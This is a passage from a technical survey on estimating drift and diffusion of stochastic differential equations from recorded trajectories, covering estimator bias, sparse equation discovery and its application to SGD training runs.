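The same fit estimates the diffusion if δᵢ²/Δ replaces δᵢ/Δ. If each φ is 1 inside one bin and 0 elsewhere, the fit reproduces the bin averages. If the only function is x itself, the drift estimate is a line through the origin with slope Σxᵢδᵢ/(ΔΣxᵢ²). With functions that extend across all the bins, as x does, every increment contributes to every coefficient, but the estimate is still limited to combinations of the chosen functions.

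### The fourth coefficient

The fourth coefficient helps to detect noise that Brownian motion cannot describe. If the increments are normally distributed with variance DΔ, the average of δ⁴ is 3D²Δ², so M₄ is about 3D²Δ and goes to zero as the interval shrinks. If x instead makes sudden jumps of size J at a rate r, a jump occurs in a fraction rΔ of the intervals, so the average of δ⁴ is about rΔJ⁴ and M₄ stays near rJ⁴ however short the interval is. By Pawula's theorem, if the fourth coefficient is zero, so are the third and all those above the fourth. The Arctic study estimates coefficients up to the sixth for this reason.

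SGD has no interval shorter than one step, so M₄ cannot reach zero. A more informative check is to subtract the average increment, divide the average of δ⁴ by three times the square of the average of δ², and see how this ratio changes with the sampling interval. The ratio equals 1 for normal increments. In the earlier example with two training examples, the noise in each step is ±2 and the ratio is 1/3, the lowest possible value. Over ten steps the noise adds up and the ratio rises to about 0.93. If the ratio stayed far from 1 over hundreds of steps, the noise would have heavy tails or its strength would vary over the record. The check requires a lot of data because a few of the largest increments dominate the average of δ⁴.

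### How the errors fall with more data

Over a time interval Δ, an increment δ has a systematic part of size fΔ and a random part of typical size √(DΔ). Ronceray (2024) explains in *Learning dynamical models from stochastic trajectories* that the random part dominates over short times, while the drift shapes the motion over long ones. A single drift sample, δ/Δ, has variance D/Δ, which grows as the interval shrinks.

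Averaging N such samples divides the variance by N. Since NΔ is the total time observed, T, the variance of the estimated drift is

D/T.

Sampling a trajectory more finely gives more samples of the drift, but the variance of each sample grows in the same proportion. When the drift is constant, the increments add up to the overall displacement, so the recordings in between don't affect the estimate.

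Finer sampling improves the estimate of the diffusion D, unlike that of the drift. For normal increments δ, δ²/Δ has mean D and variance 2D² at any sampling interval Δ, so the average over N increments has variance 2D²/N. About 200 increments are enough for an error of 10%, and 20,000 for 1%.

A different estimator would not improve these rates. In *Exact and Approximate Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Multivariate Diffusions under High-Frequency Sampling*, Nguyen (2026) proves that, for a broad class of SDEs, the errors of the exact maximum likelihood estimator fall as 1/√T for drift parameters and 1/√N for diffusion parameters. Nguyen also proves that this estimator is efficient, meaning that no other estimator does better in the limit. If T is fixed, the drift parameters therefore remain uncertain even if the trajectory is recorded more often.

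For a run that has settled around a minimum with drift −κx, the variance of the estimated slope is about 2κ/T. This variance does not depend on the strength of the noise, because stronger noise also spreads x more widely, which makes the slope easier to estimate. With a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the standard SDE has slope −1 and the second-order SDE has slope −1.05. Distinguishing them with a standard error of 0.02 requires T = 5,000, or 50,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, the slopes differ by 0.005, and a standard error of 0.002 requires T = 500,000, or 50 million steps.

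### Replicas

These figures assume that the run keeps returning to the same states, which training does only near the end, if at all.

In the example with two training examples and η = 0.005, the diffusion is 0.02 and the drift near x = 1 is about −2. A run takes about ten steps, or 0.05 units of training time, to get from 1 to 0.9, so its estimate of the drift there has a standard error of √(0.02/0.05), or about 0.6. Recording more often is impossible, and running for longer doesn't help because the run has left that region. Averaging over a hundred replicas reduces the error to about 0.06.

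Pooling many short paths is also common outside machine learning. In *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026) fitted one drift and one diffusion to the histories of 148 countries and territories between 1992 and 2022, and did the same for 25 historical regions. Pooling assumes that all the paths follow the same equation. This is a strong assumption for countries, but it is true by construction for replicas of a training run, as long as x includes everything its future depends on.

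Even with replicas, the full diffusion matrix is hard to estimate for a network with many weights. The matrix for d weights is symmetric and has d(d+1)/2 distinct entries, which is 500,500 for 1,000 weights. An estimate from the increments of 50 replicas at one moment has rank at most 49 after subtracting their mean, so it shows zero noise in at least 951 independent directions. Measuring the gradient noise directly at fixed weights avoids this problem, but it is no longer recovery from a trajectory. The diffusion matrix for three order parameters has only six distinct entries, each a function of three variables, and a few hundred replicas could be enough to estimate them.

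### Bias from the sampling interval

More data reduces random error but leaves the error that comes from the length of the interval. To derive it, write 𝓛u = fu′ + ½Du″ for the rate at which the average of u(x) changes, as given by Itô's lemma. Expanding in Δ gives

E[δ | x]/Δ = f + ½Δ𝓛f + …

E[δ² | x]/Δ = D + Δ(½𝓛D + f² + Df′) + …

The error in the first line arises because the drift changes as x moves during the interval. The estimator returns the average drift over the interval, while the SDE needs the drift at its start. *Error Bounds for a Diffusion Model-Based Drift Estimator* (2026) separates this error from the others and notes that the averaged drift depends only on the SDE and the interval. In the second line, ½𝓛D accounts for the same effect in the diffusion. The term f² comes from the systematic part of the increment, and Df′ arises because the drift acts on noise that has already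 entered. Near a minimum, f′ is negative, so the drift pulls x back towards the minimum and removes some of the noise before the next recording.

For a linear drift −κx, the estimated slope is −(1 − e^(−κΔ))/Δ, which is 5% too shallow at κΔ = 0.1 and 37% too shallow at κΔ = 1. For SGD along a direction of curvature λ, κΔ is roughly ηλk, where η is the learning rate and k is the number of steps between recordings. If ηλ = 0.001, κΔ reaches 0.1 when recordings are 100 steps apart. If ηλ = 0.5, it exceeds 0.1 even when every step is recorded. A schedule for saving the weights that works for a network's flat directions can therefore be useless for its sharp ones.

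The sampling interval can also change which kind of model fits best. *Bayesian comparison of Langevin dynamics for cell motility from positional observation* (2026) compares models of the same crawling cells at different sampling intervals. A model with memory fit best at 5 seconds, and a different model fit best at 80 seconds. At 640 seconds, plain Brownian motion best fit 233 of the tracks.

### Higher-order estimates

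Wanner and Mezić (2023), in *On Higher Order Drift and Diffusion Estimates for Stochastic SINDy*, prove error bounds for the regression estimates. They assume that the path is ergodic, which means that over a long time it visits every region in fixed proportions. In one variable, the coefficients of the drift satisfy, to leading order,

bias ≤ ½C₁‖𝓛f‖Δ and variance ≤ C₂‖D‖/T.

The double bars stand for a root mean square over the states visited. C₁ and C₂ depend on the chosen functions and the distribution of states, and become large when two functions are nearly proportional on the data. The bias of the diffusion coefficients is also proportional to Δ, while their variance is proportional to Δ/T, in line with the error rates above.

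They then reduce the bias by combining several recordings. The second-order forward difference uses three,

f(xₙ) ≈ (−3xₙ + 4xₙ₊₁ − xₙ₊₂)/(2Δ),

with weights chosen to cancel the term ½Δ𝓛f. The remaining bias is −⅓Δ²𝓛²f, so halving the interval quarters it. The trapezoidal estimate keeps the simple increment but compares it with the average drift at its two ends,

½[f(xₙ) + f(xₙ₊₁)] ≈ (xₙ₊₁ − xₙ)/Δ,

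which leaves a bias of −Δ²𝓛²f/12. Both have counterparts for the diffusion.

The central difference from ordinary calculus, (xₙ₊₁ − xₙ₋₁)/(2Δ), estimates a derivative well on a smooth path but can fail on a noisy one. Once a noisy path has settled around a minimum, regressing the central difference on xₙ gives a slope of zero on average, because xₙ is equally correlated with xₙ₋₁ and xₙ₊₁. The error arises because the difference includes the noise that led to xₙ. Wanner and Mezić avoid it by multiplying both sides of the regression equation by functions of the earliest state, which is independent of all the noise that follows. The trapezoidal estimate needs the same correction.

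The tests used simulated SDEs, with 1,000 paths each. For a noisy Van der Pol oscillator, which moves around a closed loop, the trapezoidal estimate reduced the mean error of the drift by almost two orders of magnitude at some sampling intervals. The relative error stopped falling at about 2 × 10⁻⁴ because the paths were too short to average out more of the noise. For a particle in a double well, the variance was large compared with the bias of every method, even over 20,000 units of time, because the particle spends most of its time where the drift is close to zero. The drift is also close to zero when SGD is near a minimum, so a higher-order formula is worth using only when there is enough data for bias to be the main source of error.

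### Centred and uncentred squares

The conventional diffusion estimate averages the squared increments δ². A centred estimate subtracts the estimated drift first and averages (δ − fΔ)². This removes the f² term from the bias but leaves ½𝓛D + Df′.

The difference can be large early in training. In the case with two training examples, at x = 1 with η = 0.005, the true diffusion is 0.02, but uncentred squares of single steps give 0.04. Recording only every ten steps raises this estimate to about 0.20, ten times the true value, because the contribution of the squared drift grows in proportion to the interval. Centred squares over the same interval give 0.018.

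Wanner and Mezić found that centring reduced the error in the diffusion estimate by 20–30% for the double well, where the drift is usually small. It reduced the error by half to almost one order of magnitude for the Van der Pol oscillator, and by nearly two orders for a noisy version of the Lorenz system, which is chaotic and has a very large drift. Without centring, the estimate for the Lorenz system was still off by more than 20% at the shortest interval, 0.0002.

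In *Score-Based Modeling of Effective Langevin Dynamics with State-Dependent Mobility*, Giorgini (2026) compared the centred and uncentred estimates and got mixed results. In a two-dimensional system that rotates as it relaxes, the uncentred estimate had smaller diffusion errors. In simulations of the fitted equations, it also reproduced the target correlations over time better for sampling intervals up to 0.2, although it reproduced the long-run density worse. In a chain of twelve spins with 36 variables, one component of the uncentred diffusion was wrong by at least 56% at every interval. Simulations of the uncentred fit diverged once the interval reached 0.073 (every second recording), while those of the centred fit diverged from 0.292 (every eighth).

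The expansion above suggests a reason. Near a stable point, f² is positive and Df′ is negative, so they partly cancel. Centring removes the f² term and leaves the Df′ error without that offset. In a linear SDE that has settled, the average estimate is therefore too low by a fraction of about ½κΔ without centring and κΔ with it. The spins, however, precess rapidly, which contributes a large f² with little inward pull to offset it, so centring should help there. For a training run, I expect centring to matter most during the descent and to have a smaller and possibly harmful effect around a minimum.

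### Likelihood methods

All the estimates so far treat the interval as short. A likelihood method asks how probable each recorded value is, given the previous one, under an SDE with trial parameters, and then picks the parameters that make the whole record most probable. The probability of moving from x to x′ in time Δ is the transition density. With the exact transition density, the length of the interval causes no bias, and intervals of different lengths can be mixed. This is useful when the learning rate changes during training, because equal numbers of steps then take unequal amounts of training time. (The diffusion changes as well, since it is proportional to η, and the model has to include that.)

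The exact transition density is rarely available, so the usual substitute is the Euler–Maruyama density, a normal distribution with mean x + fΔ and variance DΔ. With constant D, maximising the resulting likelihood gives the same estimates as the drift regression and centred squares, and so has the same bias. Nguyen shows that this method underestimates the noise amplitude of a linear SDE by a fraction of about ½κΔ.

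Error bars do not reveal this bias. In one of Nguyen's simulations, nominal 95% intervals for a noise amplitude contained the true value 67% of the time with 1,000 observations, but only 54% of the time with 16,000. Between the two cases, the sampling interval shrank to a third of its length, while the error bars shrank to a quarter of theirs. In a coarser design, with κΔ = 0.63 for the fastest variable, the Euler–Maruyama intervals for that variable's rate of return never contained the true value in 200 simulated datasets, whereas intervals from the exact likelihood contained it in 86% of them. More elaborate approximations to the density did not reliably help, and intervals from the third-order approximation also missed the true value every time. Nguyen's formulas for the bias were accurate once κΔ was below about 0.1.

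*DynGMA* (Zhu and Li, 2024) handles longer intervals by dividing each into short substeps. Within a substep, it approximates the transition density by a normal distribution whose mean follows the drift without noise and whose covariance comes from linearising the drift around that path. It then chains the substeps into a mixture of normal distributions. The mean squared error of one substep of length h is at most proportional to h² times the square of the diffusion. This suits SGD well, since its diffusion is proportional to the learning rate. But the number of normal distributions in the mixture multiplies with every substep, so the method takes little compute only when a few substeps are enough.

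Giorgini avoids the need for short intervals in another way, by matching how correlations change from one time lag to the next. In the two-dimensional system, the errors in the recovered drift and diffusion stayed nearly constant up to an interval of 0.1, while those of the Kramers–Moyal estimates rose rapidly. The method requires a stationary distribution, so it can be applied to a run that has already settled but not to the descent.

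Even with the same data and model, the fitting method can affect which properties of the system a fitted equation reproduces. In *A Response Theory Probe for Learned Stochastic AI Simulators, Tested on Lorenz-63*, Böger, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) trained one network architecture on a noisy Lorenz system in several ways, including regression on single steps and fitting over several steps at once. Whether the result had the right long-run statistics or the right slow relaxation depended on the fitting method. The multi-step versions rarely met the standard for long-run statistics but recovered the slow relaxation in three quarters of their simulations. Someone who checks only one of these properties could easily accept an equation that gets the other wrong.

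### A worked example

Take SGD on a quadratic loss with curvature 1, gradient-noise variance 1 and learning rate 0.1. One step is

θₙ₊₁ = 0.9θₙ − 0.1ξ,

and the long-run variance of θ is 0.01/(1 − 0.81) = 0.0526. Suppose the record is long enough to make sampling error negligible.

With every step recorded, the average increment is −0.1θ over 0.1 units of training time, so the estimated drift slope is −1. With every tenth step recorded, θ shrinks by a factor of 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 over one unit of time, so the estimated slope is 0.349 − 1 = −0.651. Under the exact transition law of a linear SDE, the mean shrinks by a factor of e^(−κΔ) over a time Δ. Setting e^(−0.1κ) = 0.9 gives κ = 1.054, and recording every tenth step gives the same κ because 0.9¹⁰ = e^(−κ).

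The table shows each method's estimates for a linear drift and a constant diffusion. The last two columns give the long-run variance of the fitted SDE in continuous time, which should be 0.0526.

| Method | Slope, every step | Slope, every tenth | Diffusion, every step | Diffusion, every tenth | Variance, every step | Variance, every tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple increments, uncentred squares | −1 | −0.651 | 0.105 | 0.069 | 0.0526 | 0.0526 |
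| Simple increments, centred squares | −1 | −0.651 | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.05 | 0.0355 |
| Second-order forward difference | −1.05 | −0.863 | 0.1105 | 0.091 | 0.0526 | 0.0526 |
| Trapezoidal | −1.053 | −0.966 | 0.1108 | 0.102 | 0.0526 | 0.0526 |
| Exact transition law of a linear SDE | −1.054 | −1.054 | 0.1109 | 0.1109 | 0.0526 | 0.0526 |

Centred squares of single steps correctly measure the gradient noise as 0.1, but the fitted SDE then has a long-run variance of 0.05, which is too small. Uncentred squares overstate the noise but give the right variance at any sampling interval. Once a run has settled, the average of θ² stops changing, so the average of δ², where δ is the change in θ over one sampling interval, must equal −2 times the average of θδ. This is the balance between noise and drift that sets the variance of a linear SDE. With a nonlinear drift, the balance involves other averages,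 so uncentred squares are no longer guaranteed to give the right variance. This is consistent with Giorgini's finding that they produce a worse long-run density.

The variance also depends on the simulation method. Simulating the centred fit in steps of 0.1 instead of in continuous time reproduces SGD's variance of 0.0526, because each simulated step has the same mean and variance as an SGD step.

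These estimates all come from the same run but match different theories. Simple increments and centred squares reproduce the standard SDE. If the diffusion is allowed to depend on θ, uncentred squares give 0.1(1 + θ²), the modified diffusion of Ignashin and colleagues. The second-order forward difference gives exactly the drift of the second-order SDE, −1.05, but not its diffusion, 0.1. The exact transition law gives both terms of the Hessian-aware SDE. A reported match between a recovered equation and a predicted one therefore means little unless we know which estimator was used with which approximation.

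A fairer test is to simulate the predicted SDE, record it at the same interval as SGD and apply the same estimator to both records. With every step recorded, simple increments give a slope of −0.952 for the standard SDE and −1 for SGD. With every tenth step recorded, they give −0.632 and −0.651. The recording interval biases both figures in each pair, so the gap between them is a real difference between the standard SDE and SGD.

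## Choosing a sparse equation, tested on systems whose equation is known

Estimating a drift by regression requires a list of candidate functions, called the library. Nobody knows in advance which functions belong in the equation for a training run, but a long library is less likely to leave out the right ones. With noisy data, however, least squares gives every function a non-zero coefficient, so with a library of twenty functions, the estimated drift has twenty terms even if the true drift has two. Sparse regression removes the terms that contribute little. The short, readable equation that remains can still be wrong, so researchers test the method on systems whose equation they already know.

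### Stochastic SINDy

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) for ordinary differential equations. Boninsegna, Nüske and Clementi (2017), in *Sparse learning of stochastic dynamic equations*, extended it to SDEs. For one recorded quantity x, the procedure is:

1. Choose a library for the drift and another for the diffusion, for example 1, x, x², x³ and sin x.
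2. Evaluate every function at every recorded state. This gives a table with one row per increment and one column per function.
3. Fit δ/Δ with the drift library and δ²/Δ with the diffusion library by least squares.
4. Set the smallest coefficient in each fit to zero and refit the others.
5. Repeat step 4 until few terms remain, and use cross-validation to decide how many to keep.

*Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Stochastic Delay Differential Equations* (Breda, Conte and colleagues, 2025) allows the drift and diffusion fits to use different libraries and sparsity settings. This suits SGD, because its drift could be simple while its gradient noise is complicated.

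The original SINDy deletes all coefficients below a threshold at once, and the user typically has to choose the threshold, as *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) points out. Boninsegna and colleagues found this unreliable for noisy systems, so they remove one term at a time. With either method, the candidate functions should have similar scales. If x is around 10, a coefficient of 0.001 on x⁴ contributes about 10 to the drift, but it would be among the first removed because it is small.

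Cross-validation splits the data into several parts, fits the equation to all but one, and measures the error on the part left out, repeating this until each part has been left out once. If removing a term sharply increases the error, the equation needs that term.

With replicas, it also matters whether averaging comes before or after the regression. Breda and colleagues simulated 1,000 paths of a noisy population model in which one drift coefficient was 2. When they averaged the increments from nearby states across all paths and then ran the regression, the error in this coefficient was about 0.0001. When they instead ran a sparse regression on each path and averaged the coefficients, the error was 0.58, probably because each noisy fit drops different terms and averaging cannot undo that.

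### A particle in a double well

In their first test, Boninsegna and colleagues simulated a particle with constant diffusion and drift

−2x³ + 12x² − 18x + 3,

which pulls it towards one of two resting points. They recorded five runs of ten million steps each, averaged the increments in 90 bins and used a library of 20 functions, including powers up to x¹⁰ and several sines and cosines. The algorithm kept exactly the right four terms:

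−1.96x³ + 11.82x² − 17.84x + 2.98.

The equation with four terms had a cross-validation error of 0.00015. Removing one term raised the error to 0.9, and adding a fifth, proportional to sin x, lowered it to 0.00008. The true equation has no sin x term, so picking the lowest error would have kept a wrong term. The number of terms was instead chosen by looking for the largest jump in error as terms were removed.

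A second library contained the same four functions and 16 new ones, many of them narrow bumps. The algorithm returned seven terms. It had dropped the constant and compensated with three bumps and a squared hyperbolic tangent. The resulting curve still followed the true drift closely, with an error of 0.0056. The algorithm never restores a function it has removed, so one bad deletion can lead to an equation that fits well but has the wrong terms.

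To measure how often this happens, Boninsegna and colleagues drew 100 random libraries of 50 functions, each containing the four correct functions. At the largest sampling errors, the algorithm did not find the right equation with any of them, and it failed with a few libraries even without noise. Trying every combination of up to four functions from a pool of 100 did find the right equation, but there are 3.9 million combinations of four alone.

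### Why a wrong equation can fit

Two library functions can be nearly interchangeable over the states that a run visits. For example, the mode amplitude w of a linear network with target strength 2 has drift 2w(2 − w), or 4w − 2w². If the run has settled and w fluctuates around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the correlation between w and w² is about 0.9999 over the range from 1.9 to 2.1, and the line 8 − 4w nearly matches the true drift. At w = 2.1, the line gives −0.40, compared with a true drift of −0.42.

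Both equations have two terms, so a preference for short equations does not help choose between them. If the diffusion is constant, the likelihood would favour the correct one by two standard errors only after about 6,400 units of training time, or 640,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Yet their drifts differ greatly at the start of learning. At w = 0.001, the true drift is 0.004 and the line gives 8.

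A run that starts near zero would rule out a linear drift within a few units of training time, because the drift is zero at both ends and 2 in the middle, which no straight line can match. The early part of training therefore helps find the form of an equation, even though a run passes through it only once.

One can also choose library functions that are uncorrelated on the data, such as suitable polynomials. Boninsegna and colleagues warn that this can make the terms harder to interpret. For example, a mixture of w and w² may be convenient for regression without corresponding to anything in the theory.

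### How much evidence a term needs

The jump in the double-well test was clear largely because binning had averaged away most of the noise. Without binning, each value of δ/Δ in the one-weight example with η = 0.005 has a noise variance of 4, while the mean square of the drift is only 0.02 once the run has settled. Deleting the entire drift would raise the average error on new increments from 4 to 4.02, which is easy to miss on a plot.

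Gerardos and Ronceray (2025), in *Principled model selection for stochastic dynamics*, work out how much a term should improve the log-likelihood before it is kept. Adding a useless term always raises the log-likelihood a little, by ½ on average. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard rule for comparing models, keeps a term if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. A useless term passes this test with probability 0.157, however long the record is. If the library contains 16 useless terms and their improvements are independent, at least one passes about 94% of the time. Cross-validation overfits for similar reasons.

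Their own criterion, PASTIS, demands an improvement of log(n₀/p) per term, where n₀ is the size of the library and p is roughly the acceptable chance of including a useless term. For 20 functions and p = 0.001, the threshold is 9.9. A real term improves the log-likelihood by about

T⟨g²⟩/(2D),

where g is the part of the drift that the other terms cannot imitate and the brackets denote an average over the record. In the settled one-weight example this is T/2, so even showing that there is a drift takes about 20 units of training time, or 4,000 steps.

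Gerardos and Ronceray tested PASTIS on four simulated systems, including a noisy Lorenz system and a model of competing species. Given enough data, it found exactly the right terms almost every time. SINDy with a fixed threshold worked well at low noise but much worse at high noise. In most of PASTIS's failures, a wrong equation with the same number of terms as the right one had a higher likelihood, as the line could in the example above, so no penalty on the number of terms could have prevented them.

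### What a recovered drift means for an order parameter

The double-well test recorded the particle's full state. An order parameter is only a projection of the weights, so unless closure holds, an equation in the order parameter alone can contain only an average drift.

Let z be the recorded value. Boninsegna and colleagues prove that, as the number of recordings grows and the interval between them shrinks, least squares converges to the best approximation, within the library, of the average drift over all full states with that value of z. The average weights each state by how often the system visits it at equilibrium. The same holds for the diffusion. If z is the complete state, no averaging is needed and the result is the original equation. The theorem covers the least-squares fit but not the removal of terms, and it assumes equilibrium sampling, which a network in the middle of training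 does not provide.

The second test applies the averaging to a particle that moves in a plane with seven wells arranged in a ring. Only its angle φ is recorded. At radius r, the angle has drift 7 sin(7φ)/r² and diffusion 2/r². The average of 1/r² is about 0.94, so the theorem predicts a drift of 6.61 sin(7φ) and a diffusion of 1.88. From ten million steps and a library of 20 functions, the algorithm recovered a drift of 6.39 sin(7φ) and a diffusion of 1.90, with one term each. Simulating the recovered equation also reproduced the distribution of angles and the slow rates of hopping between wells. The averaging works here because the radius settles much faster than the particle changes wells.

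In a network, the omitted variables may never settle. Take the smallest deep linear network, with two weights a and b, output ab times the input, and a target of 1. With unit input variance and no noise, the mode amplitude w = ab has drift

(a² + b²)(1 − w) = √(4w² + c²)(1 − w),

where c = a² − b² stays constant during training. If the weights start out equal, c is 0 and this is the familiar 2w(1 − w). At w = 0.1, the drift is 0.18 for a run with c = 0 and 0.92 for one with c = 1. Pooling equal numbers of both gives 0.55, which describes neither run. The regression has done nothing wrong here, but its answer depends on how the experimenter chose the starting weights.

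### Magnetisation in a spin system

In *Machine learning stochastic differential equations for the evolution of order parameters*, Carnazza, Carollo and colleagues (2024) tried to learn such an equation for the Ising model, a system with thousands of hidden variables. The model is a grid of spins, each +1 or −1, that tend to align with their neighbours. Its order parameter is the magnetisation, the average of all the spins. Below a critical temperature, most spins align and the magnetisation settles at a nonzero value.

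Instead of a library, they used two small neural networks, one for the drift and one for the diffusion. For the drift, they gathered all recorded magnetisations close to a given value, averaged the increments that followed and fitted the network to these averages. They could not fit it to single increments because the noise was larger than the drift. For the diffusion, they kept a running total of squared increments and used its rate of growth over 500 time steps as the target.

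This works because of averaging within each time step and across steps. One spin flip changes the magnetisation of a 128 × 128 grid by a fixed jump of about 0.00012, unlike Brownian motion. But each time step contains 16,384 attempted flips, and the sum of many small, weakly dependent jumps is close to normal. Averaging over the window of 500 steps then reduces the sampling error to about 6%, if successive increments are independent. The window must still be much shorter than the time the magnetisation takes to settle.

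The learned drift gave a critical temperature of 2.271; the exact value is 2.269. Just below that temperature, the settled magnetisation grows as a power of the distance from it. The estimated power was 0.156, 25% above the exact 0.125. Both estimates depend only on where the drift crosses zero. Doubling the drift everywhere would leave them unchanged, so they are weak evidence about its size. Paths simulated from the learned equation do depend on the drift's size, and they behaved similarly to the real ones.

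A second system, the contact process, models an infection spreading along a line of 100 sites. Once no site is infected, the infection cannot return, so the drift must be zero at zero density. The learned drift was not zero there, because every run in the data started with all sites infected, and runs at high infection rates rarely reached low densities. As a result, epidemics simulated with the learned equation never died out, although some in the original process did. The learned diffusion correctly fell towards zero at low density.

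SGD also moves in jumps, but summing them smooths the noise less reliably. The magnetisation averages over thousands of spins that flip roughly independently, whereas the noise in an overlap comes from the examples in the batch. With a batch size of 1, each jump reflects a single example, however many weights the network has. Summing over steps still helps if the jumps have moderate tails and depend little on earlier jumps. In a network's sharpest directions, though, the weights relax within a few steps, so any window long enough to smooth the noise also distorts the drift.

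### Colloids: finding the coordinates first

Carnazza and colleagues knew which order parameter to use, whereas Evangelou, Yeh and colleagues (2022) derived theirs from simulation data in *Learning Effective SDEs from Brownian Dynamics Simulations of Colloidal Particles*. They simulated 210 microscopic particles that an electric field pushes together into a crystal, and applied diffusion maps to about 11,000 snapshots. This method measures the similarity between every pair of snapshots, treats similar ones as neighbours in a random walk and uses the slowest-decaying patterns of that walk as coordinates. Two coordinates were enough, and they varied with the usual measures of compactness and crystalline order, though no pair of those measures matched them exactly.

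The group then used two methods to fit an SDE in these two coordinates. For the Kramers–Moyal estimate, they ran 300 short simulations from each of about 2,800 snapshots. They also trained a neural network by maximising the Euler–Maruyama likelihood, which needed one short simulation per snapshot and about a hundredth of the data. The two estimates were similar, and their differences were about as large as the spread among 200 retrained networks. The average of 100 paths simulated from the neural network's equation followed the full simulation more closely than the Kramers–Moyal average did. The neural network's equation also agreed qualitatively with laboratory recordings of 204 particles.

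The researchers had to use different time steps for the drift and the diffusion. A step of 1 gave a reasonable drift but a much too large diffusion, so they froze the drift and refitted the diffusion with a step of 0.125. This is a sensible fix, but it leaves open whether one SDE describes the coordinates at both time steps. The diffusion also seemed to vary with position, which they attributed to the network fit and not to the particles.

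Short bursts are easy to run in machine learning, because one can repeatedly load the same saved weights and train for a few steps with different batches. Each burst starts from known values of all the omitted variables, so it measures the drift at one set of weights rather than the average drift over all weights with the same order parameters.

### Tests for a recovered equation

In a real training run, nobody can look up the correct coefficients. A recovered equation should at least predict increments that played no part in the fit, preferably from whole replicas held back for this purpose. For each one, compute

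(δ − fΔ)/√(DΔ).

At short intervals, these values should have mean 0 and variance 1 in every region of the state space, and successive values should be uncorrelated. A non-zero mean in one region points to a missing drift term there, and a variance other than 1 points to an incorrect diffusion term. Because noise dominates short increments, a small average error is weak evidence that the drift is correct.

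The drift can be tested over longer times by simulating many paths of the recovered equation from the replicas' starting points and comparing the two distributions at several moments. Comparing only the final distribution is not enough, because doubling both drift and diffusion makes everything happen twice as fast but leaves the long-run distribution unchanged. Some methods also use the long-run distribution in the fit. *Nonlinear stochastic modeling with Langevin regression* (Callaham, Loiseau and colleagues, 2020) does so to keep its equations realistic, but agreement with that distribution is then no longer an independent check.

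The coefficients should also stay the same when the sampling interval changes, after correction for the estimator's bias. Callaham and colleagues explain that omitted variables often make the noise correlated over short times. They look for a sampling interval long enough for the noise to be treated as independent, but short enough to avoid distorting the estimates. SGD with momentum, for example, adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, which correlates successive steps. If the fraction is 0.9 and the loss is flat, estimating the long-run diffusion from single steps gives a value 19 times too small. Recording every few hundred steps would remove most of this error. If no range of intervals gives stable coefficients, an SDE in the chosen variables is probably the wrong model.

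The Chapman–Kolmogorov test checks directly for memory. If the future depends only on the present state, the probability of going from x to z in two intervals is the probability of going from x to y in the first times the probability of going from y to z in the second, summed over every intermediate state y. With binned data, one estimates a matrix P of transition probabilities for one interval and checks whether P² matches the matrix estimated for two intervals.

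Suppose that half the replicas in a bin leave it with probability 0.1 per interval and the other half with probability 0.5, because of some omitted variable, and that none return. On average, 70% remain after one interval, so P² predicts that 49% remain after two. The true figure is the average of 0.9² and 0.5², or 53%, because the slower replicas make up a growing share of those that remain. P² misses this change because it is computed from the bins alone. Detecting a gap of four percentage points takes a few thousand replicas, so passing the test with little data is only weak evidence that x has no memory. Coarse bins can also produce such gaps even when x has no memory.

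Bursts give a more direct check of closure. One can run many bursts from each of two sets of weights with the same order parameters and compare the average increments. If these differ by more than sampling error, closure fails. One can then add another order parameter or, as Breda and colleagues do for systems with delays, include past values of x in the library. Either choice enlarges the state space and makes the equation harder to estimate.

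## Equation discovery applied to training runs

Researchers have applied equation discovery to logs from real optimisers, but mostly to speed up or classify training runs. They did not aim to test an SDE, so drawing conclusions about drift and diffusion from their fits requires some care.

### Learned Gradient Flow

Norman, Maute and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Gradient Flow*, use SINDy to make engineering optimisation cheaper. A single gradient in these problems can require a full physical simulation, so a formula that predicts the next few steps saves a lot of computation. Their optimiser, Learned Gradient Flow (LGF), repeats a cycle:

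1. Run an ordinary optimiser for K steps and record the variables.
2. Estimate each variable's rate of change from the differences between recordings.
3. Fit these rates with a library of polynomials, using sparse regression.
4. Solve the fitted differential equation forward, without computing any gradients, up to the training time of step M.
5. Hand the result back to the ordinary optimiser and start again.

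With K = 20 and M = 70, LGF skips 50 of every 70 gradients, or 71%. Norman and colleagues call this an acceleration of 250%, since M/K − 1 is 2.5. Neither figure includes the computation needed for fitting.

The fitted equation for gradient descent approximates gradient flow. Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, needs no change to the procedure, because its next step also depends only on the current variables. Adam is harder to fit because it keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, so it can take different steps from the same point. Adding these averages to the fit would triple the number of variables. But their update rules are known and take little compute, so LGF keeps those rules and uses regression only for the gradient, which it records during the K ordinary steps.

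The five test problems were finding the conductivity of a heated bar, distributing material to make a structure stiff, solving a nonlinear heat equation, inferring a material's properties from waves, and training a small neural network to represent a twisted elastic cube. The table gives the main settings. Unless otherwise noted, its last column is the squared difference between the LGF solution and the ordinary optimiser's, divided by the squared size of the ordinary optimiser's solution.

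| Problem | Optimiser | Variables | Library functions | Recordings per fit | Gradients skipped | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated bar | Gradient descent | 2 | 3 | 10 | 67% | 1.97 and 1.04, against 1.97 and 1.06 (true values 2 and 1) |
| Stiff structure | Gradient descent | 13,824, reduced to 2 | 3 | 20 | 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Nonlinear heat | Newton | 225 | 226 | 15 | 25% | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
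| Waves | Adam | 346 | 60,378 | 20 | 33% | Error against the truth of 9 × 10⁻⁴, against 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Neural network, full batch | Adam | 825 | 826 | 35 | 30% | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Neural network, random batches | Adam | 825 | 826 | 35 | 30% | 3.1 × 10⁻³ |

LGF still worked for the stiff structure when it skipped 71% of the gradients. In other problems, skipping gradients for longer stretches caused trouble. When half of the gradients were skipped in the neural network problem, the fitted equation consistently raised the loss, and Adam then had to bring it back down. The same happened late in the heat and wave problems.

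### What the LGF tests leave open

LGF fits a deterministic equation as a low-compute substitute for the optimiser. The equation has no diffusion term to compare with ηC, and Norman and colleagues do not compare its coefficients with the derivatives of the loss. The good final results are weak evidence about the drift, because the ordinary optimiser corrects the equation's errors in every cycle and both runs may be approaching the same minimum.

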